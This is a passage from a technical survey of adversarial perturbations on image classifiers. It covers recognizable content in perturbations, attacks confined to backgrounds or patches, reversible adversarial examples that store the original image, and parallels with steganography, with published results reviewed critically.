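These results all came from a single ResNet-18, so recognizable content doesn't depend on averaging over networks. *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2020) used VGG-16 and accumulated one perturbation over a random sample of 256 pictures until the network gave the target label with an average probability of at least 80%. At intervals, the method kept only the areas to which the network responded strongly and amplified them fivefold. Clear shapes of the target class emerged, such as nails. Jalwana and colleagues argue that this weakens the case that ordinary networks represent images differently from people. The result shows that an ordinary network has learned recognizable shapes. But because the method repeatedly selects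 and amplifies the strongest patterns, it can't show how much an ordinary attack relies on those shapes.

### Perturbations and saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that most influence a class score. The simplest kind is the gradient of the score with respect to the picture, which most attacks also start from. Menn and colleagues took the idea of using noisy copies from SmoothGrad, a method that makes saliency maps clearer by averaging gradients over noisy copies of a picture. For a single small step under an ℓ2 budget, the perturbation is proportional to the gradient of the loss, so averaging such perturbations over noisy copies is essentially SmoothGrad. This makes it not very surprising that objects appear in the averages.

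Class activation maps, another kind, combine the outputs of a network's last convolutional layer into a coarse heat map for one class. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) compared these maps with targeted perturbations. It also divided each picture into a grid, removed the perturbation from one cell at a time, and measured how the scores for the true and target classes changed. The perturbation in some cells mainly lowered the true class's score, in others it mainly raised the target class's score, and in some it did both. The first two effects resemble masking and generation, though the paper measured changes in scores, not what people can see.

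The two effects often occurred in different places. When an attack turned a Japanese spaniel into a bullfrog, the suppressing cells matched the map for the spaniel in the original picture, and the promoting cells matched the map for the bullfrog in the attacked one. Attacks confined to the true class's region needed much larger changes, because they could no longer strengthen the target class elsewhere. This is consistent with the strong effect of the object part in the 2023 experiment, where any wrong answer counted as a success. The cells matched the maps worst for an iterative sign method, which changes every pixel, and best for an attack that changes only a few areas.

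Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, got single-network perturbations to concentrate on the object by adding a constraint. With x′ for the attacked picture and C⁽ˡ⁾ for the output of layer l, they minimized

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ · Σₗ ‖C⁽ˡ⁾(x′) − C⁽ˡ⁾(x)‖² + λ · ‖x′ − x‖².

Here M is the original class's score minus the highest other score, T is the attacker's target for M, and λ and λ′ weight the other two terms. The middle term keeps the outputs of several inner layers close to their original values, which prevents a tiny change from growing as it passes through the network. The last term keeps the perturbation small, as in other attacks.

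The resulting perturbations mostly changed the object, often its head, and left the background almost untouched. Elliott and colleagues drew a box around the largest changed area in 1,000 ImageNet pictures and compared it with the object's true position. With one way of choosing the area, the box was wrong for 48% of the pictures, compared with 57% for DeepFool and 44–57% for several established saliency methods. An ordinary perturbation thus indicates the object's position rather poorly, and a constrained one does about as well as a typical saliency map. These results don't show whether a person could tell from the perturbation what the object is.

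### The relabeling experiment and transfer

Menn and colleagues use their findings to reinterpret the relabeling experiment, in which a network learns real classes from pictures whose labels match only their perturbations. They suggest, as a partial explanation, that the perturbations contain recognizable features of the target class and that the new network learns from these. This fits Goh's estimate that robust features account for some of the accuracy. But the explanation relies on the generation effect, which Menn and colleagues could show only for similar classes, and most randomly chosen targets are nothing like the original class.

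Park and colleagues tested this more directly by repeating the experiment with universal perturbations. The new network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 23.2%, compared with 74.5% for perturbations made for individual pictures and 10% for guessing. When each perturbation was made for a group of pictures, accuracy was 57.4% for groups of eight and 21.8% for groups of 32. If the network had been learning from recognizable features, it should have learned more from the universal perturbations. A perturbation shared by many pictures also gives the network less variety to learn from, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, networks in this experiment seem to learn mostly from things people can't see.

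A similar explanation proposed for transfer is that perturbations weaken visible features that different networks rely on. The strong transfer of the averages fits this, but a perturbation averaged over 270 networks should transfer well even if people couldn't see what the networks' perturbations have in common. Park and colleagues found that, for every target class, universal perturbations transferred less well than individual ones to a second ResNet-18 and to VGG-16. Recognizable target features therefore don't explain why targeted attacks transfer. Masking could still explain part of the transfer of untargeted attacks, which their experiment didn't cover. Networks also overlap only partly in what they use. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) shows ten image encoders focusing on different regions of the same picture.

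Menn and colleagues also suggest why perturbations made against adversarially trained networks are easier to recognize. They argue that adversarial training favors small gradients, which removes noise and spreads the weights more evenly. In a linear classifier, if two color values are always equal, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same score as weights of 1 and 0, but their squared length is half as large. By analogy, a network with evenly spread weights would respond to the whole object, so its perturbation would show more of it. They did not test this argument on a network.

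### Detecting attacks

In 2022, Menn and colleagues hoped that recognizable content in perturbations might help detect attacks. This is difficult because a detector receives only the attacked picture and cannot separate the perturbation from it. Averaging perturbations from new attacks on that picture doesn't recover the original one. Masking alone is also hard to detect, because a change of 0.02 removes only a tenth of the contrast of an object that differs from its surroundings by 0.2, and lighting and exposure change photographs much more than that.

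Concentrating a perturbation on the object may make it harder to detect. Elliott and colleagues tested their constrained perturbations on a detector that adds random noise to a picture and measures how the class scores change, and it did not detect them. People can notice large perturbations without recognizing anything in them. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers identified more than 80% of attacked pictures at a budget of 8/255 and most from 4/255 upward, but did poorly at smaller budgets.

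## Can an attack leave chosen regions of the image untouched?

The averaged perturbations of Menn and colleagues did most of their damage on the object itself. An attacker may prefer to leave the object alone, because that is where people look. A region-restricted perturbation is zero outside a chosen part of the image. The attacker describes that part with a mask M, a list as long as the picture, with a 1 for every color value that may change and a 0 for every other one. The classifier then receives

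x + M ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If M is 0 everywhere on a dog, the dog stays pixel-for-pixel intact, and damage to the dog can't explain why the classifier now gives another label. With whole-image attacks that explanation is sometimes correct, as Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

Most gradient attacks can be confined to chosen pixels just by multiplying every step by the mask M, as Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) showed with an ordinary iterative attack in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*. They started from perturbations that transferred from one ImageNet network to another, then repeated the attacks using only 17%, 28% or 45% of the pixels. On average, 76% of the restricted perturbations still transferred.

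### Small changes to the background

Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, attacked only the background of nine pictures. A detection program drew a box around each object, and they ran PGD against the ImageNet network Inception v3 without allowing any change inside the box. The network's average confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct class fell out of its top ten for every picture. The attack changed about 49% of the pixels on average. For a picture of a hammer, it changed only 15.5%, and the network classified the picture as "hand blower".

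Nine pictures are enough to show that such attacks exist, but too few to show how often they succeed. The network had mislabeled one of the nine, a kite, before the attack. The boxes were also imprecise. Rothberg and colleagues give no perturbation budget for this test and say only that the attacked pictures look almost identical to the originals.

The result is less surprising given how many small changes add up. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 weights, an attacker who may change only half of the values can still lower the score by half as much as one who may change them all. That is 39 times the standard deviation that random changes to the same values would produce, compared with 55 times for the whole picture. Restricting the region weakens the attack in proportion to the excluded weights, so changing only the background can still have a large effect if the classifier uses the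 background at all.

### Cutting a perturbation and confining an attack

An earlier result seems to conflict with this one, but it came from a different kind of attack. Menn and colleagues attacked the whole picture and then removed the object part of their averaged perturbations. With only the background part left, the test networks still labeled 61–69% of the pictures correctly. Rothberg and colleagues kept the object fixed during the attack, so PGD searched for background changes that work next to an unaltered object.

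For a linear classifier with an ℓ∞ budget, the two operations give the same perturbation, because the best change to each value depends only on that value's own weight. In a deep network, the best change in one place can depend on what has changed elsewhere. Let u be a change to the object and v a change to the background, each between −1 and 1, and suppose that they raise the loss by

3u + 2uv − v.

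The best attack on the whole image sets u = 1 and v = 1, which raises the loss by 4. Restoring the object sets u back to 0 but leaves v at 1. The loss is then 1 lower than before the attack, so the remaining background change helps the classifier. An attack confined to the background would instead set v = −1 and raise the loss by 1.

The two experiments differ in other ways too. Menn and colleagues tested their perturbations on networks that the attack had not used, while Rothberg and colleagues had full access to the network they attacked. This difference probably explains some of the gap. Measuring how much of the gap comes from cutting alone would require making both kinds of background perturbation for the same network, with the same mask and budget.

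### Objects are easier to attack than backgrounds

Attacks that change only the background can work, but attacks on the object usually need less change. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared the two by changing very few pixels. They separated object from background with segmentation programs and checked the results by eye. Their attack uses no gradients. It maintains 400 candidate changes, each with a position and a color. For up to 100 rounds, it combines them at random and keeps the ones that lower the network's confidence most. The table gives the share of pictures on which the attack changed the label.

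| Network and pictures | Pixels changed | Anywhere | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 92.0% | 79.0% | 48.2% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 1 | 11.2% | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1 | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Confining the one-pixel attack to the object reduced its success very little, while confining it to the background cut its success by more than half in most cases. The ImageNet rates come from 420 pictures per network, so the 1.0% for ResNet-50 is four pictures. The search also misses some solutions. On VGG-16, changing five pixels of the object succeeded slightly less often than changing three (79.0% compared with 79.6%), although a five-pixel attack could have made the same changes. Because a candidate outside the allowed region has no effect,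 an attack on a smaller region wastes more of its search. Differences in area could therefore explain part of the gap between object and background.

Ozbulak and colleagues controlled for area by perturbing equal numbers of pixels in a central square, in a frame around the edge, and at random positions. With about 17% of the pixels, perturbations made on ResNet-50 that transferred to VGG-16 had an average ℓ2 length of 2.79 in the center, 3.81 at random positions and 4.32 in the frame. The center of a photograph usually contains at least part of the object. Perturbations at random positions were smaller than those in the frame, probably because many random pixels also fall on the object.

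For the same pair of networks, the unrestricted attack needed perturbations with an average length of 3.76, longer than those confined to the center. Every region-restricted perturbation is also a whole-image perturbation, so the shortest one for the whole image can't be longer than the shortest one for a region. The difference in length therefore shows that the unrestricted attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient, was inefficient in ℓ2. The averages for restricted attacks also include only the perturbations that still transferred, which may belong to images that are easier to attack. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that restricted attacks might undermine defenses that guarantee robustness up to a stated size, but a valid guarantee also covers restricted perturbations up to that size.

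### Larger changes in the background than on the object

An attacker doesn't have to choose between changing a region freely and not touching it. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, gave the object and the background separate budgets. They start from the idea that an attacker needs to avoid suspicion, and that people can see a change without finding it suspicious if it is somewhere they pay little attention to. Their dual-perturbation attack maximizes

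L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · S(x + δ), with ‖F ⊙ δ‖ ≤ ε_F and ‖B ⊙ δ‖ ≤ ε_B.

F and B are the masks for the foreground and the background. S is the share of a viewer's gaze that would fall on the foreground, as predicted by DeepGaze II, a model of where people look. A larger λ makes the attack work harder to keep the background inconspicuous. The attack is a form of PGD:

1. Start from random changes within each region's budget.
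2. Compute the gradient of the whole expression at the current picture.
3. Take one step in the foreground and a larger one in the background.
4. Pull each part back within its own budget, join the two parts and repeat from the second step.

Tong and colleagues attacked photographs from ten ImageNet classes with perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 2 in the foreground and 20 in the background. If each region covers half of a 224 by 224 image and the attack spreads its changes evenly within each region, these limits allow changes of about 2/255 per color value in the foreground and 19/255 in the background. A network they had adversarially trained with a single ℓ2 budget of 2 classified fewer than 10% of the attacked images correctly.

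Tong and colleagues describe this as defeating state-of-the-art defenses, but they allowed the attack ten times the perturbation length that the network had trained against. The result shows that robustness to small changes everywhere doesn't extend to large changes in places people ignore. It is weaker evidence that the changes wouldn't look suspicious, since no people judged the pictures. DeepGaze II usually predicted that more than 90% of the gaze would stay on the foreground, but Tong and colleagues had also used it to decide which pixels were foreground. The more informative result is that raising λ moderately made the background less conspicuous to DeepGaze II and hardly weakened the attack.

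### Visible patches

In a patch attack, the attacker doesn't try to hide the change. The attacker replaces a small area of the image with a pattern p, which can use the full range of colors, so the classifier receives (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown and colleagues made a printable sticker that caused classifiers to label an image "toaster" when the sticker appeared beside another object. Attackers can use such a sticker when they can place something in a scene but can't edit the camera's image.

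An attacker can optimize a patch for one picture like any other perturbation. To make a patch that works in many scenes, the attacker averages the loss over many pictures and positions at each step, much as for a universal perturbation. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) made such patches, covering about 2% of the pixels and none of the main object. The patches fooled Inception v3 with high success rates, and a single patch could work on different pictures and in different positions. A person would see the patch but still name the object.

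### Letting the attack choose the region

In all these attacks, someone decides in advance where the changes may go. A group-sparse attack instead looks for a small number of compact regions that are sufficient to change the label. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, divide the picture into overlapping square windows and add a penalty to the attacker's loss for every window that contains a change:

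Σ over windows g of [ 1 − exp( −‖δ_g‖² / 2σ² ) ],

where δ_g is the part of the perturbation inside window g. When σ is small, a window costs almost 1 if anything in it changes noticeably and 0 if nothing does. The penalty is then close to a count, which gives a gradient method little to follow, so the attack begins with a large σ and reduces it in stages. A further term keeps the largest single change small.

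The changes cluster because the windows overlap. For CIFAR-10, the windows are 4 by 4 pixels and start at every pixel, so a pixel away from the edge belongs to 16 of them. Sixteen changed pixels scattered far apart touch 256 windows, while the same number in a 4 by 4 block touch only 49.

Heshmati and colleagues report 100% success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This rate isn't comparable with success rates at a fixed budget, because the attack relaxes its penalties and tries again whenever it fails. The attack also doesn't spare the object. It is partly meant to show which areas a network depends on, and it can change those areas first. An attacker who wanted to keep the object unchanged would still have to add a mask.

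### Why one budget does not describe these attacks

A more exact threat model for attacks that change pixels in place gives each color value its own limit, |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ. The table shows these limits for typical ℓ∞ versions, on a scale where 1 is the full color range.

| Attack | Limit on the object | Limit elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| Background only | 0 | 4/255 |
| Dual-perturbation | 4/255 | 20/255 |
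| Patch beside the object | 0 | 1 inside the patch, 0 outside it |

The background-only attack in the second row falls within an ordinary budget of 4/255, so a classifier that withstands every perturbation of that size also withstands this attack. No single ordinary budget matches the dual-perturbation attack. A test at 4/255 leaves out most of its changes, while a test at 20/255 also permits large changes to the object, which may alter what the picture shows. In an example from Tong and colleagues, bears in a photograph remain easy to recognize after changes of 40/255 to the background but become ambiguous after changes of the same size to the bears themselves.

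Patches fit a single budget even less well. The only ℓ∞ budget that covers every patch is 1, which allows an attacker to replace the entire picture. Measuring in ℓ2 doesn't help, because patches are large by that measure too. A patch covering 2% of a 224 by 224 picture contains about 3,000 color values, and if each changes by half its range, the perturbation has a length of about 27. A whole-image perturbation at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 has a length of at most 6.1. The limits also depend on where the patch is, which the defender doesn't know in advance, so a robust classifier would have to withstand a patch in any position.

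### A second object that absorbs the changes

Some attacks have no original image against which to measure a perturbation. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to make new pictures of a particular subject, such as one person's cat or teapot, that a classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class. Strong attacks of this type tend to distort the subject, so Jiang and colleagues add a second, less prominent object, the carrier, so that some of the changes are made to it instead of the subject. For example, they might put a minivan in the background to get a picture of a cat labeled "ambulance".

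In one version of the method, the attack proceeds as follows.

1. Generate a picture of the subject and mark its outline with a segmentation program.
2. Have the generator repaint the background with the carrier in it.
3. Add some noise by running the generator partly in reverse.
4. Let the generator remove the noise in 15 steps, and at each step push the picture in the direction that raises ResNet-50's confidence in the target class.

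The outline controls only where the carrier goes. The pushes in the last step act on the whole picture, so they can also change the subject, whereas a mask would keep the subject's pixels intact.

Jiang and colleagues explain why a carrier should nevertheless protect the subject. At every step, they rescale the gradient to a fixed overall size. Let g_S, g_C and g_R be the parts of the gradient on the subject, the carrier and the rest of the picture. The size of the push on the subject is then proportional to

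‖g_S‖ / √( ‖g_S‖² + ‖g_C‖² + ‖g_R‖² ).

If the subject's part has length 3 and the rest has length 4, this ratio is 3/5, or 0.6. Adding a carrier with a gradient of length 12 reduces the ratio to 3/13, or about 0.23. Their theorem states that any carrier with a nonzero gradient makes the ratio smaller if the other two parts stay the same. In real pictures they won't stay exactly the same, because a new object also changes how the network responds to everything around it. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect less distortion but doesn't guarantee it.

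The experiments covered 20 subjects and 30 target classes, or 600 pairs. Similarity in the table compares the image network DINOv3's descriptions of the subject before and after the attack, and is 1 if they are identical. "Pasted" means Jiang and colleagues placed the subject on a newly generated background, and "painted in" refers to the version above.

| Carrier | ResNet-50 gives the target label | Target in the top five of other networks | Similarity of the subject |
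|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 2.2% | 0.953 |
| Related object, pasted | 96.5% | 7.2% | 0.986 |
| Related object, painted in | 95.0% | 3.0% | 0.980 |
| Target object, pasted | 98.0% | 34.2% | 0.985 |
| Target object, painted in | 99.7% | 52.1% | 0.981 |

The benefit to the subject is clearer for stronger attacks. With pushes ten times as large, every attack on ResNet-50 succeeded, and similarity fell to 0.793 without a carrier but only to 0.935 with a pasted target object. For the painted-in target object, Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.9809, exactly the same as for the weaker attack. This is odd, because the overlap between the subject's outlines before and after the attack fell from 0.993 to 0.970. The pasted result is safer evidence, and it still shows a large improvement. The paper reports no figures for related objects under the stronger attack.

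Carriers do seem to improve transfer, but these results need more caution because much of the 52.1% comes from networks recognizing the carrier itself. A "target object" carrier for the class "castle" is a castle, so a network that outputs "castle" is labeling something in the picture. Before any attack, the five other networks had the target class among their top five for about 36% of such pictures, averaged over three versions of the method. After the attack, the average was 47%. With carriers that were only related to the target class, the average rose from about 1% to 5%. Jiang and colleagues also did a count restricted to pictures in which the target class had been absent from the top five before the attack. Across both kinds of carrier, the attack moved the target class into the top five in 17–26% of cases, depending on the version.

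Jiang and colleagues painted the carrier white in the pasted pictures to test whether the target label depended on it. The network stopped predicting the target label in 597 of 1,130 successful attacks, or 52.8%. In the other 47.2%, changes elsewhere in the picture, perhaps including some on the subject, were enough to keep the wrong label.

Three people also looked at each of 5,400 attacked pictures and chose the primary subject from four options: the real subject, the target class and two unrelated classes. The majority chose the real subject for 5,398 pictures, which is strong evidence that the carrier stayed secondary. But the viewers weren't asked whether the target was also present or the picture looked altered.

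### Training with regions in mind

If networks depend too much on backgrounds, one remedy is adversarial training that attacks only the background, which Rothberg and colleagues call localized adversarial training. They hoped it would teach a network to ignore irrelevant features without discarding useful ones on the object, and so avoid the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. For CIFAR-10, they trained three small networks and treated everything outside the middle of the image as background. The table gives the networks' average cross-entropy loss, where lower is better.

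| Training pictures | Loss on clean pictures | Loss under whole-image attack | Loss under background attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.214 | 54.00 | 2.96 |
| Attacked everywhere | 0.405 | 2.34 | 0.52 |
| Attacked in the background | 0.211 | 45.37 | 0.23 |

Background training nearly removed the effect of background attacks without increasing the loss on clean pictures, where the 1.6% improvement is small enough to be chance variation between training runs. The network remained almost defenseless against whole-image attacks. Its loss under them was 45.37, while a network that gave each of the ten classes 10% confidence would have a loss of 2.30. The protection carried over much better on handwritten digits, where the loss under whole-image attack fell from 68.19 to 0.55.

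The background attack in this training may also have been weak. As written, Rothberg and colleagues' algorithm runs PGD on the whole image and then resets the values outside the allowed region. A network trained on perturbations cut in this way may not withstand an attack confined to the background from the start. The cutting could also help explain why their background attack on CIFAR-10 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy only from 95.17% to 59.26%.

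Tong and colleagues instead trained on dual-perturbation attacks, which include small changes to the object. Their network was up to 40 percentage points more accurate under such attacks than the one trained with a single budget of 2. It was also about 20 points more accurate under ordinary ℓ2 attacks larger than 3, with little loss of accuracy on clean pictures. Training requires masks, but the finished classifier doesn't, so an attacker can't defeat it by fooling a segmentation program. However, the network was trained on far larger changes than the one it was compared with. Without a third network trained on larger changes everywhere, it's hard to tell whether the benefit came from separating the regions or from the larger budget. The test set also had only 100 pictures.

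*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* (2025) likewise leaves important regions, marked by people or by a saliency program, unperturbed during training so that the network can keep learning predictive but fragile features there. The paper reports higher clean accuracy, with robustness maintained at several budgets. This approach is risky because these regions tend to lie on the object, where Wang and colleagues found networks easiest to attack. A network trained this way needs testing with attacks confined to the unperturbed regions, since an average over whole-image attacks could hide a weakness there.

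## Can a perturbation store an image region so that it can be recovered?

A patch destroys the part of the picture it covers unless the attacker saves that part somewhere. A reversible adversarial example is an adversarial image that also carries the data needed to restore the original. Its main proposed use is privacy. The owner of a photograph publishes the adversarial version, which unauthorized classifiers mislabel but trusted programs can restore. An ordinary perturbation would also mislead the classifiers, but it would permanently alter the photograph and make it less useful for purposes such as forensics. Reversibility matters most when other people receive only the published copy, since the owner could simply keep the original file.

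*Unauthorized AI cannot Recognize Me* (2018) combined an ordinary attack with reversible data hiding, which writes data into an image so that a reader can extract the data and restore the image exactly. The method makes an adversarial image and then writes the perturbation into it. To recover the original, a reader extracts the perturbation, which restores the adversarial image, and then subtracts the perturbation from it. *Emerging Applications of Reversible Data Hiding* (2018) gives military images as an example of images for which permanent damage is unacceptable.

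A stronger perturbation usually takes more data to describe, and storing more data in the picture distorts it further. *Reversible Adversarial Attack based on Reversible Image Transformation* (2019) avoids this by disguising the original picture as its adversarial version, so the amount of stored data hardly depends on the strength of the attack.

### Saving what a patch covers

In *Reversible Attack Based on Local Visible Adversarial Perturbation*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use the rest of the picture to store the region under a patch.

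1. Train a patch that works on many pictures, and search for the position where it best fools the network on this one.
2. Compress the covered region with the image format WebP and convert the result to bits.
3. Write the bits into the pixels outside the patch, using the blue values first, then red, then green.
4. Write the patch's coordinates and the settings for reading the data into the upper left corner.

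The third step uses prediction-error expansion. The program predicts each color value from its neighbors and changes the difference p between the actual and predicted values to 2p + i, where i is the bit being stored.

If the value predicted from the neighbors is 100 and the actual value is 103, the difference is 3. To store a 1, the program computes 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and changes the value to 107. A decoder that makes the same prediction of 100 finds a difference of 7. Since 7 is odd, the stored bit is 1. The old difference is (7 − 1)/2 = 3, so the original value is 100 + 3 = 103. To store a 0, the program would have changed the value to 106. The decoder must restore the values in an order that makes each of its predictions match the program's.

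In this example, storing the bit changes the value by 4. If the prediction had been off by 40, the change would have been 40 or 41, so storing data does less damage in smooth areas, where predictions are good. Each color value can hold at most one bit, so a pixel outside the patch can hold at most three bits, while storing a covered pixel takes 24. Even without compression, a patch could therefore cover up to about a ninth of the picture. The patches that Chen and colleagues used cover only 3–6%, so compression mainly reduces the damage to the rest of the picture.

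They tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. The table gives the share of pictures on which the attack succeeded.

| Share of picture covered | Patch without stored data | Patch with stored data | 2019 image transformation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 87.7% | 81.3% | 73.4% |
| 4% | 96.6% | 91.6% | 85.7% |
| 5% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 90.8% |
| 6% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 95.3% |

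Storing the data lowers the attack's success rate by 6.4 percentage points for the smallest patch but only 1.2 for the largest, even though the largest needs more data. Larger patches probably fool the network by a wider margin, so other changes to the image are less likely to reverse the result.

An owner who wants privacy usually doesn't know which classifier will examine the picture, and adversarial patches are far from reliable protection against an unknown one. When Chen and colleagues made 4% patches for one of four networks and tested them on the other three, the attacks succeeded in 43.0–76.4% of cases.

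### Storing a whole perturbation or a whole picture

*DP-TRAE* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores a perturbation that covers the whole image, with a budget of 8/255. An exact record would take too much space, so the method first simplifies the perturbation by changing a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same amount, which can be −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8. Huffman coding, which gives shorter codes to more frequent values, needs at most 2.4 bits per pixel on average to encode these five possibilities. The method writes the codes into the lowest bit of each color value, which provides three bits per pixel.

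The attack starts with gradients from three known networks and then improves the perturbation by querying a fourth, DenseNet-121, whose internals it can't access. It fooled DenseNet-121 on 99.0% of the pictures. Its success rate ranged from 41.9% to 92.2% on six other networks that it had neither queried nor used for gradients.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection*, store the whole original image. They target vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, rather than classifiers. A diffusion model repaints the photograph, which leaves no simple list of changes to save, so an invertible neural network, whose calculation can also run backward, merges the original and the repainted version into one picture. Running the network backward on that picture gives an approximation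 of the original.

Three vision-language models were tested on guessing people's sex, income, education, occupation and marital status from photographs. They scored 0.31 on average with the originals and 0.19 with the protected versions, so the protection is partial. Storing the original also made the protection slightly weaker on most measures than repainting alone.

Both of these papers call their recovery lossless, but the recovery they measured is only approximate. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), 20 · log₁₀(255 / e), where e is the root-mean-square error on a 0–255 scale. PSNR has no finite value for an exact copy. The last column gives approximate errors calculated from the reported averages.

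| Method | What the picture stores | PSNR of the restored picture | Approximate error, in steps of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | region under the patch | reported as exact | 0 |
| Du and colleagues | simplified perturbation | 48.94 dB | 0.9 |
| Lu and colleagues | whole original | 44.37 dB | 1.5 |
| Lu and colleagues, after PNG | whole original | 36.35 dB | 3.9 |
| Lu and colleagues, after JPEG | whole original | 30.29 dB | 7.8 |

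The "100% recovery rate" that Du and colleagues report means that a network classified all the restored pictures correctly. Their method loses some detail, probably in large part because it overwrites the lowest bits. The loss that Lu and colleagues report after PNG compression is surprising because PNG preserves every color value. A likely reason is that the network produces fractional values, which a normal image file has to round.

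Errors of one or two steps are invisible, and a classifier will usually label the restored picture correctly. These errors could still matter in forensic work, where the owner may need to show that the restored picture is identical to the original.

### Who can undo the attack?

Storing the original in the perturbation doesn't protect it from classifiers if everyone can restore it. Lu and colleagues designed their method to recover the photograph from the published picture alone, so anyone who obtains the invertible network can restore the photograph and give it to a classifier. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the owner should assume that someone will do so. Du and colleagues allow for encrypting the stored data, which would limit recovery to people with the key.

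*Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026), a paper on face recognition, requires a credential for recovery. Its method also hides an arbitrary code in the protected picture, which a small decoder network can read back. A mismatch between the hidden and decoded codes suggests that somebody has significantly altered the picture, but according to the paper, this check is not cryptographic proof of ownership.

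A key protects only the stored data. Someone without the key can still try to remove the perturbation or train a classifier that resists it. The owner can't update copies that others have already downloaded, while classifiers continue to improve.

Restoration also doesn't make any classifier more robust. An authorized classifier classifies the image correctly because it receives the original, and it would still fail on the adversarial version. Reversibility doesn't defend against hostile attackers either, because they have no reason to include the data needed to undo the perturbation.

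### How much data fits within the usual budget?

The following calculation is not from a published source. With a budget of 8/255, an attack such as the fast gradient sign method normally raises or lowers each color value by the full 8 steps. If the direction of each change stays the same but its size can be any whole number of steps from 1 to 8, the size can store three bits per color value, because there are eight possible sizes.

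A reader can recover these bits without knowing the original picture by dividing each color value by 8 and taking the remainder. Suppose a color value is 100 and the attack raises it. The new value is between 101 and 108, and these eight numbers all have different remainders when divided by 8. To store the bits 110, the binary form of 6, the attack picks 102, because 102 = 12 × 8 + 6. The same method works when the attack lowers the value to between 92 and 99.

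A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, so it can store 9,216 bits this way, which is 37.5% of the raw picture's 24,576 bits. If the data looks random, the average change is 4.5 steps instead of 8. Storing less data can preserve more of the attack's strength.

| Bits per color value | Allowed sizes of change | Bits stored | Share of the raw picture | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0% | 8 |
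| 1 | 7–8 | 3,072 | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 6,144 | 25% | 6.5 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 9,216 | 37.5% | 4.5 |

Color values near the ends of the scale are an exception, because the attack can't lower a value of 3 or raise a value of 252 by 8 steps. It can instead raise every value below 8 and lower every value above 247. This keeps the full capacity but sometimes moves a value in the wrong direction for the attack. The data also survives only in a file that preserves every color value exactly, so JPEG compression would destroy it. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) points out that many attacks produce fractional color values and that rounding them can undo a weak attack. Choosing whole steps avoids this problem.

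Without compression, the 9,216 bits could hold a region covering 37.5% of the picture, but not all the information needed to restore the whole picture exactly. Each original color value could be any of 16 numbers, up to 8 steps above or below the new one, so identifying it takes four bits, and each value stores only three. Restoring the whole picture exactly therefore requires compression, which works on photographs because neighboring pixels are similar.

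In the earlier linear example with 3,072 weights, the full perturbation lowers the score by 0.96. Storing three bits per value reduces the average drop to 0.54, which varies by only about 0.005 across different random-looking data. The attack would therefore still succeed on a picture with a score of 0.5 for almost any stored data. An enormous number of adversarial versions of that picture fit within the budget, and the attacker can choose freely among them. This would need to be tested on a deep network.

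A classifier that is robust at 8/255 would withstand this attack whatever data the perturbation stored, because every change stays within that budget. But withstanding the attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because storing data weakens the attack.

### Hiding a message and fooling a classifier

Steganography is hiding a message so that others don't notice it. Bonnet and colleagues compare it with adversarial attacks. Both slightly change a picture to move it into a chosen region of the space in which a program analyzes it. That region represents a secret message in steganography and belongs to a wrong class in an attack.

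In deep steganography, one network turns a secret picture into a faint perturbation, which is added to another picture, the cover. A second network then recovers the secret from the combined picture. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) made such perturbations that worked with any cover. The recovered secrets were off by an average of about 3.5 steps per color value. As with universal adversarial perturbations, a person sees almost only the cover, while the network's output depends mainly on the perturbation.

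Zhang and colleagues attribute both effects to high frequencies, the fine detail that changes quickly from pixel to pixel. Photographs consist mostly of smooth, low-frequency content, so a network can pick out even a faint high-frequency perturbation. When they simply reduced a secret picture to a tenth of its contrast, the decoder could recover it without a cover, but not when they added it to one. Smoothing the perturbations made both hiding and attacking less effective.

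They also combined the fine detail of one photograph with the smooth content of another. People mostly see the second photograph in these hybrids. In one version of the test, the network VGG-19 gave the first photograph's label in 20.39% of cases and the second's in 0.52%.

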